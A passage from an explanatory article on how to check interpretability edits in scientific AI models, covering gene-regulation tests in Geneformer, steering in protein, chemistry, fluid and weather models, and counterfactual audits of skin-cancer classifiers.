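At least one feature responded to 92 of the 100 silenced genes, so Geneformer's activations do reflect a change in the cell. But the responding features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

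One possible reason was that the SAE was trained only on leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells, and at the best of four layers, 5 of 48 transcription factors passed. None of the five was among the original three. If each transcription factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or three would pass on average, so both results are close to what chance could produce.

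Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which control which, and that this limitation comes from the model, not the SAE. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The test didn't require Geneformer to predict the effect of silencing a gene, because the input cells already contained that effect. It also didn't use the ablations. Although the cells came from a laboratory, the answers came from TRRUST, a curated database that lacks many real targets and doesn't specify which ones matter in leukaemia cells.

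The test may also lack sensitivity. On average, only 2.54 features responded to each silenced gene, which leaves few genes to compare with a short list of targets. A useful control would be to run step 4 on the measured changes in gene activity, without any model. If the genes that changed in the laboratory also failed to match TRRUST for most transcription factors, the same failure in Geneformer would be little evidence against the model.

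### Why genes that are active together need not control each other

Even with a perfect database, an edit could do well on labels and badly on experiments. Suppose gene A activates both B and C, and neither B nor C affects the other:

B = A + noise

C = A + noise

If A has a variance of 1 and each noise term has a variance of 0.25, the correlation between B and C is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best prediction of C from B rises by 0.8 for every unit that B rises, and training rewards a model for making that prediction. But C doesn't change if a biologist silences B.

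Suppose the model has a feature for this group of genes. The feature gets a sensible label because B and C belong to the same pathway. It also has a good specificity ratio, because ablating it changes the model's predictions for B and C more than for unrelated genes. Neither the label nor the ratio depends on whether B controls C.

Two real genes, MKI67 and CDK1, are nearly interchangeable as signs that a cell is dividing, but silencing them has very different effects. One Geneformer feature that Kendiukhov labels as mitosis, or cell division, is most active on MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB. Pathologists use the protein from MKI67 as a marker of dividing cells, but cells that lack it can still divide, whereas CDK1 drives division.

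In principle, a model could partly learn the difference. If its data also include A, it can learn that B adds nothing to the prediction of C. But many transcription factors behave differently when the cell modifies the protein, and this doesn't necessarily change the amount of RNA. The cause is then missing from the model's data, and B remains the best available predictor of C.

### Comparing edits with measured effects

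*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion study, compares the ablations with silencing experiments more directly. It sets a feature to zero at one layer and measures the change in every feature at later layers, this time cancelling the SAE's reconstruction error. Across both models, it found 96,892 sizeable effects of one feature on another.

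These results look good when judged against database labels. In the main Geneformer experiment, 52.9% of the effects between labelled features were between features that shared at least one label. Some effects resembled textbook sequences of events, such as a feature for DNA damage affecting one for the checkpoint that stops a damaged cell from dividing.

To compare the effects with experiments, Kendiukhov translated them into predictions about genes, taking the top ten genes for each feature and pairing every gene on the first feature's list with every gene on the second's. If ablating the first feature lowered the second, Kendiukhov predicted that silencing the gene from the first list would lower the activity of the gene from the second. 282,250 pairs could be compared with the Replogle data.

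The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of the pairs. The correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the effects was 0.038, which is practically zero. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included more genes that responded than expected by chance, at p < 0.05. About 30 silenced genes would pass this test by chance alone.

Even 56.4% may overstate the agreement. Kendiukhov compares it with 50%, but about 80% of the effects in the main Geneformer experiment were negative. If 60% of the measured changes were also negative, unrelated predictions would agree in direction 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. The 60% is only an illustration, because the study doesn't report the share of negative changes in the laboratory data. Shuffling the predictions among the genes would give the right baseline. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for chance agreement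 between two experts who both usually say yes.

The translation method may also hide some real knowledge. Two lists of ten genes make 100 pairs, so if a feature's effect reflected one real case of regulation, the other 99 pairs could still be wrong. Ablating a feature also removes a pattern spread over many genes, whereas a biologist silences one. The study is therefore good evidence against using these circuits to predict the effect of silencing a gene, but weaker evidence that the models contain no information about regulation.

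Kendiukhov had earlier studied the same models' attention weights, which determine how much each gene's representation draws on the others, and reached a similar conclusion. Kendiukhov describes the methods as independent. They examine different parts of the models but share models and reference data, so a gap in TRRUST could affect more than one of them.

### Later evidence on the negative result

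Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, where they avoided the problem of incomplete databases by simulating cells. They wrote the rules for how 128 genes affect one another and trained a version of scGPT on the simulated cells. They then added a prediction module and trained the model further on cells in which they had perturbed each gene in turn. To check whether the model relied on the right genes, they used attribution, which traces a prediction backwards and estimates how much each input contributed to it.

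With the whole network of rules as ground truth, one attribution score recovered direct links modestly but significantly better than chance (p = 0.001). The chance baseline came from randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. This is a harder control than comparing with random genes, because a gene with many links will match many predictions whatever the model has learned.

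They then simulated a real biologist's limited knowledge of only a few links. For each perturbed gene, they revealed which of the six most strongly affected genes it controlled directly. All the scores beat random genes, but none clearly beat the rewired networks. The scores had picked out genes that changed a lot, without separating direct targets from the rest.

Beating random genes isn't good evidence that a model has learned which genes regulate which. But Geneformer's poor score against TRRUST doesn't prove that it has learned nothing about regulation, because the same simulated model passed with a full answer key and failed with a sparse one. The simulated model had trained on perturbed cells, though, an advantage that Geneformer lacked.

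Kendiukhov suggests that models need such training to learn regulation, but it may not be enough. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three predictors trained on silencing experiments in four cell lines. For silenced genes absent from the training data for the target cell line, the average correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.37 to 0.40 for a simple linear method on the same inputs.

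Most of that accuracy came from familiar responses. The predictors did well on RPL6, a ribosomal gene, because the training data included some other ribosomal genes, and silencing those has similar effects. They did badly on SNAPC5, because silencing it had effects unlike any in the training data. Across all unfamiliar responses, the correlation fell to between 0.07 and 0.14. Researchers who test an edit against silencing data should therefore report results for genes with unfamiliar responses separately, since a model can predict familiar responses from similar training examples.

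### Steering a cell's identity

Steering experiments try to change the whole cell. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* reports that raising and lowering single features in AIDO.Cell changed the predicted activity of related genes in opposite directions. Steering a combination of features also moved CD4+ T cells towards the profile of CD8+ T cells. Broadly, CD4+ cells coordinate an immune response, and CD8+ cells kill infected cells.

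*Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (Yanovsky, 2026), a project journal that appears to cover the same work, gives more detail. One entry, *Steering single features* (2026), starts from the expectation that amplifying a feature will raise the activity of its genes and suppressing it will lower that activity. A feature for B-cell identity behaved that way, but multiplying a feature for defence against viruses by 5 lowered the activity of the antiviral genes, and multiplying it by −5 raised it.

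The entry describes the viral feature as a "repressor" and treats both results as successes. But if either direction counts as a success, the test can't show that a feature has the opposite of its expected effect. An edit of that strength may also push the model outside its natural range, where its response could reverse. Smaller edits would show whether the antiviral genes first rise and then fall as the edit gets stronger.

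The scoring doesn't offer much protection either, because Gene Ontology supplied both the feature names and the labels for the genes that changed. A match is useful because it shows that the edit affected the kind of genes that activate the feature, but it isn't independent evidence about biology.

The CD4+ to CD8+ result has the same limitation, since the steered cells exist only as predicted profiles. Immunologists could suggest a better test. Developing T cells need a transcription factor called ThPOK to become CD4+ cells, and in mice without a working version, many cells that would have become CD4+ become CD8+ instead. If the model has learned what keeps the two types apart, lowering ThPOK in its input should move a developing cell toward CD8+. Yanovsky reported one test of this kind, on the transcription factor TBX21, and concluded that AIDO.Cell doesn't represent the direction from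 the factor to its targets. The test covered only one gene, but its result agrees with Kendiukhov's in a different model.

Kendiukhov also tried to steer immune cells towards maturity, using 14 Geneformer features that were more active in mature cells. All three features from the last layer moved every cell towards maturity, while most features from earlier layers moved cells away from it. The shifts were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.003 on a similarity scale that runs from −1 to 1. A feature that is more active in mature cells therefore doesn't necessarily make cells more mature, even inside the model.

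Edits that remove technical differences may be easier to check. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports interventions that reduce technical effects in the outputs of single-cell models while keeping the main biological signal. Laboratories usually record which machine or batch a cell came from, so researchers can test whether an edit removed that information without asking anyone to interpret a feature.

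### Proteins and DNA

Protein models read a protein as a string of amino acids, and curators often label individual stretches of the string. This allows a more precise match than a list of 20 genes. *InterPLM* compared SAE features in the protein model ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot labels such as binding sites and structural regions, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

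Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label. Recall is the share of labelled regions where the feature is active. A feature that is active everywhere has perfect recall but poor precision, so it scores badly.

In its best layers, *InterPLM* found up to 2,548 features that matched a label, covering up to 143 labels, compared with 46 neurons covering 15 labels. Some apparent false matches pointed to entries missing from the database. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025), known for its tool InterProt, found both general features and features specific to one family of proteins, and built an interface for inspecting them.

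*InterPLM*'s main steering example used proteins in which the amino acid glycine recurs at regular intervals, as in collagen. Raising the activation of a feature for this pattern at one glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at hidden positions further along. This is good evidence that the feature influences how the model continues the pattern. But the result was a change in the model's probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a steered protein would fold or work.

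For some questions about proteins, laboratory measurements of three-dimensional structure are a firmer standard than labels. These measurements exist for many proteins and show which amino acids touch. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite studies that used interventions to investigate how protein models trained only on sequences predict these contacts. Researchers can compare an edit that removes a predicted contact with the measured structure, regardless of the feature's label.

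*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* describes ablating and steering features in EpiBERT, which models how accessible different stretches of DNA are in a cell. The study compares these features, which distinguish cells grown in a laboratory from cells taken directly from tissue, with three kinds of annotation. Each sample's origin is a documented fact, as with batch records, so it is better ground truth for the interventions than the annotations are.

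The best-known DNA model is Evo 2, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2026. They found SAE features that match annotated parts of genomes, including the boundaries of protein-coding segments, binding sites for transcription factors, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. They also ran laboratory tests on some DNA that the model had designed, and confirmed that it had the intended pattern of accessibility in cells. But they produced those designs by generating many candidates and choosing among them with separate predictive models, not by steering features, so the experiments support the design method but don't test the feature labels. To test a label in the laboratory, researchers could steer the feature for a transcription factor's binding site, synthesise the resulting DNA and a sham-edited version, and measure whether the factor binds to one more than the other.

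## Chemistry and physics: checks that can be calculated

Researchers can calculate the answers to many questions in chemistry and physics from accepted theory, whereas a biologist has to run an experiment to find out what silencing a gene does. For example, if researchers edit a weather model so that a hurricane's winds get stronger, they can use the equations of motion to calculate roughly how steeply the pressure must fall toward the storm's centre.

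Researchers can write such a number down before the edit and use it to score thousands of real and sham edits without a panel. Violations can also be clear, since a carbon atom with five bonds or a negative amount of ozone is wrong however sensible the rest of the output looks.

Passing the check is weaker evidence. It shows that the output is plausible, but it is little evidence that the feature is labeled correctly. A model trained only on examples that obey physical and chemical laws may produce outputs that obey them after almost any small edit.

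### A feature for solubility

Suppose a model generates molecules as strings of letters, and one of its SAE features seems to encode solubility in water. That label might come from correlating the feature's highest activation in each molecule with molecular properties, as *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) does. Researchers increase the feature's activation, generate 1,000 molecules and calculate the molecules' properties.

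The easiest check is valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. In ordinary neutral molecules, carbon forms four, nitrogen three and oxygen two. Free software can count the bonds instantly. The unedited model will sometimes break these rules too, so the test is whether the edit makes violations more common.

Solubility is harder. A widely used formula, which Delaney published in 2004, is

log S = 0.16 − 0.63 log P − 0.0062 M + 0.066 R − 0.74 A

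S is the solubility in moles per litre, and log P measures how much more readily the molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water. M is the molecular weight, R is the number of bonds that rotate freely, and A is the share of the molecule's non-hydrogen atoms that are in aromatic rings, such as benzene's.

Phenol is benzene with an added oxygen atom, which makes it more soluble. The formula gives log S as −2.41 for benzene and −1.98 for phenol, a 2.7-fold increase in solubility. The measured increase is about 40-fold. The formula is a small model fitted to measurements, and here it predicts the right direction but greatly underestimates the size of the change, so it could support a claim that an edit raised solubility but not a claim about how much.

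The remaining check is whether unrelated properties stayed the same. According to the formula, cutting the molecular weight by 145 raises solubility about eightfold, even if nothing else changes. A feature that only made the model write shorter molecules could therefore pass as a solubility feature. To rule this out, researchers could state in advance how much the molecular weight and number of rings may change. They shouldn't require log P to stay the same, because it is closely tied to solubility.

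The test is circular if researchers use the same formula to label the feature and to score the edit. Scoring the edit with a calculator built on different data would be better, and measuring a few of the molecules in a laboratory would be better still.

Some chemical checks use pattern matching instead of a fitted formula. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) maps features to groups of atoms using explicit patterns, which either match a molecule or don't. Researchers could score an edit to an "amine" feature exactly by counting amines.

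Calculators that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein need more caution. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* cites evidence that many of those trained on data separate binders from non-binders using only the small molecule, not how it fits the protein. An edit that raises such a calculator's score may only have made the molecules look more like typical drugs.

### Accurate models that learned the wrong rule

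Chemists often don't know exactly why a molecule binds to a protein. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) therefore invented 16 binding rules, such as "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring", and labelled real molecules according to each rule. They then trained neural networks to predict the labels and used attribution to score each atom's contribution. Their attribution AUC is roughly the probability that an atom in the rule scores higher than an atom outside it.

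| Rule for binding | Accuracy on new molecules (AUC) | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Proposed rule for the protein ADRB2 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The networks predicted almost perfectly, but for several rules the attributions pointed to the wrong atoms. Either the attributions were misleading or the networks had learned something other than the rule.

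McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules to test whether the networks had learned the binding rules. One molecule satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. They changed some atoms that had wrongly received credit and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution score. Because they searched for failures, the results don't show how common failures are, but they do show that the networks had not fully learned those rules.

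The ADRB2 case used a hypothesis about a real protein, that binding requires a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen. The attributions consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group, and the network still gave a 0.995 probability of binding to a slightly altered molecule that broke the rule. If researchers had removed only the nitrogen and seen the prediction change, a chemist might well have accepted the result, since the nitrogen is part of the rule. The researchers would also have needed to alter the ring to discover that the network was ignoring it.

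In tests like these, the rule determines the labels, but the network may learn something else. *WOMBAT* (2026) avoids this problem by building models by hand to detect particular groups of atoms, so the correct attribution is known exactly. Its test set includes near misses, and when the group is absent, the attribution should not single out any atom.

Sanchez-Lengeling and others also built a benchmark for molecular attributions in 2020. The choice of ground truth matters in such work. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) criticises a task that used measured solubilities but scored the attributions against each atom's calculated contribution to log P. A network that had learned solubility correctly could get a lower score, because solubility depends on more than log P.

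Chemists' general expectations can also expose a fault when there is no known correct answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a molecule in which several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because the network's design didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

### Steering molecules and materials

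Recent work has moved from explaining predictions to changing them. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) steers a molecule generator toward a reference molecule by adding that molecule's SAE features. It scores the results with Tanimoto similarity,

T = c / (a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of structural patterns in the two molecules and c is the number they share.

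For most reference molecules, steering made the generated molecules more similar to one another, but it made them more similar to the reference in only some cases. The difference matters because an edit that merely reduced variety would also make the outputs alike. The score shows this difference, which a few selected pictures could hide. These comparisons do not test whether the steered molecules behave like the reference in the laboratory.

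*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, from July 2026, examines Google's Gemma 4. Many laws about materials have a direction. For example, most metals get stronger as their crystal grains get smaller. The study used 60 relations from materials science, 40 of them directional, and compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the physical input went up or down. The change in the model's activations had the correct direction for 39 of the 40, while controls based on wording were near chance.

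In an earlier step of the study, activations for 72 prompts formed groups that matched physical mechanisms, but a closer check showed that simple comparison of numbers explained the grouping equally well. A materials scientist who saw only the groups might have endorsed the wrong explanation.

The study then intervened on the activations in 12 matched cases, and in all 12 the probability of the physically correct answer moved in the intended direction. The law determines that direction in advance, so the results can be scored without a judge. But a shift in probability doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, and the model could have learned from a textbook in its training data that smaller grains make metals stronger.

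The size of the effect would be a harder test. The usual law for grain size is

strength = σ₀ + k / √d

where d is the grain diameter and σ₀ and k are constants for the metal. Reducing d to a quarter should double the second term. If an edit changed the model's internal record of grain size, its numerical answers should change by that amount.

### Adding and removing vortices

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, edited Walrus, a model that predicts how simulated fluids and other physical systems change over time. They ran it on flows with vortices and on smooth flows, recorded the activations just before the output stage, and subtracted the averages:

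Δ = average(vortex flows) − average(smooth flows)

Adding a multiple of Δ produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a swirling one. Subtraction alone would have been weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change at each step, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep vortices from forming in a smooth flow. The researchers found directions for diffusion and speed in the same way, using simulations in which a dye spread faster or slower for diffusion and simulations sampled at different frame rates for speed.

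Fear and colleagues write that such results increase their confidence that these models learn "genuine physical principles rather than superficial correlations". But they judged success by looking at pictures of the output. They didn't report calculating whether the steered flows obeyed any equation or conservation law, and they call the physical realism of the results a key open problem.

One reason for doubt is that Δ has a separate value for every location, so it contains a rough map of where the vortices were. Adding it just before the output stage might only copy that map onto the flow. When Fear and colleagues averaged Δ over all locations and added the same value at every point, a vortex still appeared, though it was smaller and less well formed. This is better evidence because the averaged Δ no longer specified where the vortex should go.

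#### What the equations would add

Walrus outputs velocity and pressure, which makes the missing checks fairly easy. The fluid in these simulations can't be compressed, so its velocities u and v in the x and y directions must satisfy

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

They also determine the pressure p, apart from a constant:

∇²p = 2ρ (∂u/∂x · ∂v/∂y − ∂u/∂y · ∂v/∂x)

Here ρ is the density, and ∇²p is positive where the pressure is lower than in the surrounding fluid. At the centre of a simple vortex, the right-hand side is positive whichever way the fluid spins, so the pressure there is low.

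In the paper's appendix, subtracting the full Δ from a smooth flow inverted the pressure pattern that adding it had produced. Weaker vortices should have flattened the pattern instead. Fear and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit a simple increase or decrease in vorticity. The edit might have created vortices in different places, which would be physically possible, or a pressure field that no such flow could have. Calculating p from the velocities would distinguish the two. The inversion disappeared with the averaged Δ.

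The diffusion result has a clearer problem, because making the dye spread faster should not change velocity or pressure. In these simulations the fluid carries the dye, but the dye has no effect on the fluid. Yet the steered flows had broader low-pressure areas and smoother velocity gradients. Fear and colleagues count the smoother gradients as encouraging, but a direction that blurs the flow in general would also produce them.

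The direction for vortices also worked on simulations of two reacting chemicals, where nothing flows, turning moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation. The equations for this system do produce spirals, but with different rates for one chemical entering and the other leaving. Researchers could look for rates that reproduce the steered sequence. If some fit well, the edit moved the model to another valid case, and if none do, it only made the model produce a spiral pattern that doesn't follow the equations.

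Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus starts a vortex in a physically valid way and then simulates it correctly, follows some altered but consistent physics, or only changes the picture. One test would be to stop steering once a vortex has formed, then compare how Walrus and an ordinary numerical simulation continue from that frame. So far, the experiments are good evidence that simple directions control swirling, smoothness and pace in several systems, but weak evidence of physical principles, because a principle also determines what must not change.

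### Hurricanes in a weather model

Weather researchers face the same uncertainty. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes two possibilities: the models may merely interpolate between past situations, or they may implicitly solve the physical equations.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, did check equations after an edit. They trained an SAE on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and found a feature active around tropical cyclones. Its F1 score against a labelled dataset was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. They then changed the feature by −50% to +50% at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Raising the feature strengthened the storm and lowering it weakened the storm, while the path stayed roughly the same.

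They tested the edited forecasts for conservation of mass, for the balance between gravity and vertical pressure, and for the balance of forces around the storm:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around the eye, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye of a storm at Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the surface to rise by about 5.5 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 60 metres per second requires 7.8. A 20% stronger wind needs a slope about 42% steeper, so an edit that scaled up the whole storm by the same factor would fail this check.

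The edited storms largely passed at moderate settings, but at +50% the storm grew out of control and became unphysical. Passing doesn't require a perfect score, because ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast learned from, isn't perfectly balanced either.

This is much stronger evidence than a realistic picture, but it may reflect GraphCast as a whole and not the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers might have repaired the forecast after the edit. Applying the same calculations to sham edits would help show whether the result reflects the feature or the whole model.

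#### Controls, and a feature with no physical meaning

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, ran sham edits of this kind but measured storm strength instead of the balance of forces. They used GraphCast features associated with convection (rising moist air) and with vorticity near the ground. In seven storms, returning these features to their normal levels reduced the predicted drop in central pressure by medians of 2.5 and 3.0 hectopascals (hPa). Doing the same to unrelated features that were active about as often reduced it by a median of less than 0.1 hPa.

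GraphCast usually underestimates how fast such storms intensify, so Gu and Last also tried raising the features. With the best setting for each storm, raising the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. But a forecaster can't know the best setting in advance, so the table shows the errors when Gu and Last chose each storm's setting using only the other six storms.

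| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature raised | 7.4 hPa |
| Vorticity feature raised | 2.5 hPa |
| Average error of the other storms added back, no edit | 2.3 hPa |

The convection edit now made forecasts worse. The vorticity edit still helped, but a simple statistical correction did slightly better. ERA5 was also an imperfect standard. Its lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa above the best measurements, so a forecast can match ERA5 closely and still badly underestimate a storm's strength.

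Gu and Last also studied a feature with no apparent physical meaning. When they rotated the weather around the globe, the feature stayed at the same points on GraphCast's internal grid, whereas a feature that represents weather should move with the weather. Ablating this feature raised the error in a standard measure of global pressure patterns by 19%, while ablating a feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. Many other grid features mattered less, but the result shows that GraphCast's skill depends partly on a feature that a meteorologist wouldn't recognise.

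### Air pollution and negative ozone

Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues tested a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts air pollution (*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, 2026). They raised nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in the input by 5 parts per billion everywhere. Predicted ozone twelve hours later was lower at 89% of surface locations, and its median was 6.1 parts per billion lower.

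The direction fits a well-known reaction, NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂. Each molecule of nitric oxide removes one of ozone, so this reaction could explain at most 5 of the 6.1 parts per billion. Other reactions might explain the rest, but no reaction can explain why some predicted ozone concentrations were negative.

Aurora also predicts negative concentrations over large areas when its input is unchanged, so a negative value after an edit isn't necessarily a result of the edit.

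Hu and colleagues then ablated ten SAE features that accounted for an especially large share of the activations at some location. Ablating the most influential one changed the forecast surface ozone by an average of 0.84 parts per billion, and by as much as 24 in one place. It also changed the other pollutants, in patterns that followed coastlines and air circulation more than chemistry. Hu and colleagues conclude that the features affect the forecast but don't correspond to single chemical processes.

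They recommend comparing features with independent calculations of how fast reactions produce and destroy each gas. A feature for ozone production should be most active where the calculated production is highest, and ablating it should lower ozone mainly there.

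## Medicine: clinicians as judges of altered images and reports

To find out what a classifier responds to, researchers alter an image until the classifier's output changes, then ask clinicians what is different about it. A dermatologist, for example, can compare two versions of a mole photograph and describe how they differ. Researchers need this judgment because no equation specifies how a mole should look after someone has altered its photograph to make it look harmless.

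In the blue jay example, researchers had already named the feature, and an ornithologist could judge whether the new label made sense. With altered medical images, researchers know that the model's answer changed but not why, and rely on the clinician to name the difference.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers in this way. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection came from publicly available smartphone apps. ModelDerm and DeepDerm came from academic research, and DeepDerm was a reproduction of a classifier once praised for its "dermatologist-level" performance. SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The preprint dates from May 2023, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published the study, according to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024).

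For each photograph, a generator network produced one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The classifier gives an image x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the researchers divided this range into ten bins. Training pushed the generator G to satisfy two conditions for any target bin c:

f(G(x, c)) ≈ midpoint of bin c

G(G(x, c), c₀) ≈ x

Here c₀ is the bin of the original photograph. The upper condition requires the classifier's score to change, and the lower one keeps the altered image close enough to the original that the generator can change it back. Another network, trained to tell real photographs from generated ones, pushed the generator to make realistic images.

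A generator may also alter things that the classifier ignores. To test for this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without red dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training images. An earlier version of the method changed the dot, so the classifier wrongly appeared to use it. Their revised version left the dot unchanged.

#### What the dermatologists named

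Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, compared benign and malignant versions of 192 photographs. Each of five classifiers had its own pair of versions for every photograph, making 960 pairs in all. The dermatologists worked independently and didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then listed the differences. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and the researchers turned those descriptions into a list of options for the rest. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, the whole task would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

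Darker pigmentation of the growth was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually shifted the prediction toward malignant, as it would for a dermatologist. DeepDerm and both apps also responded to another sign dermatologists use, atypical pigment networks, which are irregular versions of the fine mesh visible in magnified pictures of many moles.

Other differences mainly involved the skin around the growth. Hair on this skin usually made the classifiers rate magnified images as more benign, and more textured skin had the same effect on Scanoma and ModelDerm. A pinker background changed most classifiers' predictions, but the direction varied. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that treats these background properties as common signs of melanoma.

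In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the growth shifted predictions toward malignancy, most noticeably for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The generated images can't show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, because darker skin and dimmer light both darken the background. Photographing the same growths under several lights would help separate the two effects.

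Both dermatologists were co-authors of the study, though blinding reduces the risk that their expectations affected their answers. The audit would also miss any pattern that a classifier relied on but neither dermatologist could notice and describe.

#### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The list of differences is a set of hypotheses, and DeGrave and colleagues tested one of them without using a generator or a dermatologist. They took all 20,260 magnified images and shifted their colour by program. In the colour system they used, L\* is lightness and u\* and v\* together determine the colour. They left L\* alone and moved the other two values a fixed distance in a direction θ:

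(u\*, v\*) → (u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ)

Some directions make the image pinker and others make it greener or bluer. Pinker images moved DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had implied. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

This is the strongest evidence in the audit because the program changed only the colour, and changed it in every image instead of a selected hundred. It also supports the dermatologists' description of the pinkness as a tint over the whole image, not a patch of inflamed skin. A different lamp or camera setting could cause the same tint, so these classifiers might produce different results for the same patient in different rooms.

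The notes predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most. How often people notice a difference depends on how visible it is, how often the generator produces it, and how much the classifier uses it.

Pinkness was also easy to test. DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to add or remove an atypical pigment network without changing something else, so the evidence for the more medical items on the list comes only from the generated pairs.

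#### Agreement with dermatologists and accuracy

The dermatologists picked the more suspicious image in each pair, which shows whether the images a classifier rates as more malignant also look more malignant to them. DeGrave and colleagues plotted each dermatologist's agreement with each classifier as Cohen's kappa but didn't give the numerical values. Most classifiers' ratings generally matched the dermatologists' choices, but on magnified images ModelDerm's matched less often than expected by chance. ModelDerm had been trained only on ordinary photographs, and on magnified ones it treated darker pigmentation as a sign of a harmless growth.

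Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, but SIIM-ISIC was more accurate on ordinary photographs, even though its training data included none.

One possible explanation is that classifiers get higher agreement on altered pairs when they use obvious signs. Suppose a classifier uses only how dark a growth is. The versions it rates as malignant will be visibly darker, so dermatologists will agree with it on nearly every pair, but it will miss pale melanomas. A classifier that uses subtler patterns could be more accurate and still produce pairs that look much alike to a dermatologist.

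A model that follows a dermatologist's reasoning can also make the same mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless growth as malignant because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have sent it for biopsy for the same reason.

These findings come from five classifiers, most of them based on designs from 2020 or earlier. None of the five did well on a set of 282 biopsy-confirmed growths that were absent from their training data. Newer models, such as those in the 2026 comparison with 652 physicians, may respond to different image features, but researchers could repeat the procedure on a current model.

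### Google's panel and the eyeliner

Traynis (2023) wrote in *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, that such audits are easier because physicians can identify medically meaningful features. Traynis also took part in a panel at Google that included both physicians and non-physicians.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023, published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues studied eight prediction tasks, including several that doctors can't perform by looking at the image. Their generator, StylEx, learned to reproduce images while preserving the classifier's predictions. They then adjusted its internal settings one at a time and kept those that most often moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. These settings are called attributes. Because the panel saw one attribute at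 a time, a striking change was less likely to hide a subtle one.

The table gives one attribute for each task.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | The panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Probable confounder |
| Front of the eye | High blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
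| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings |
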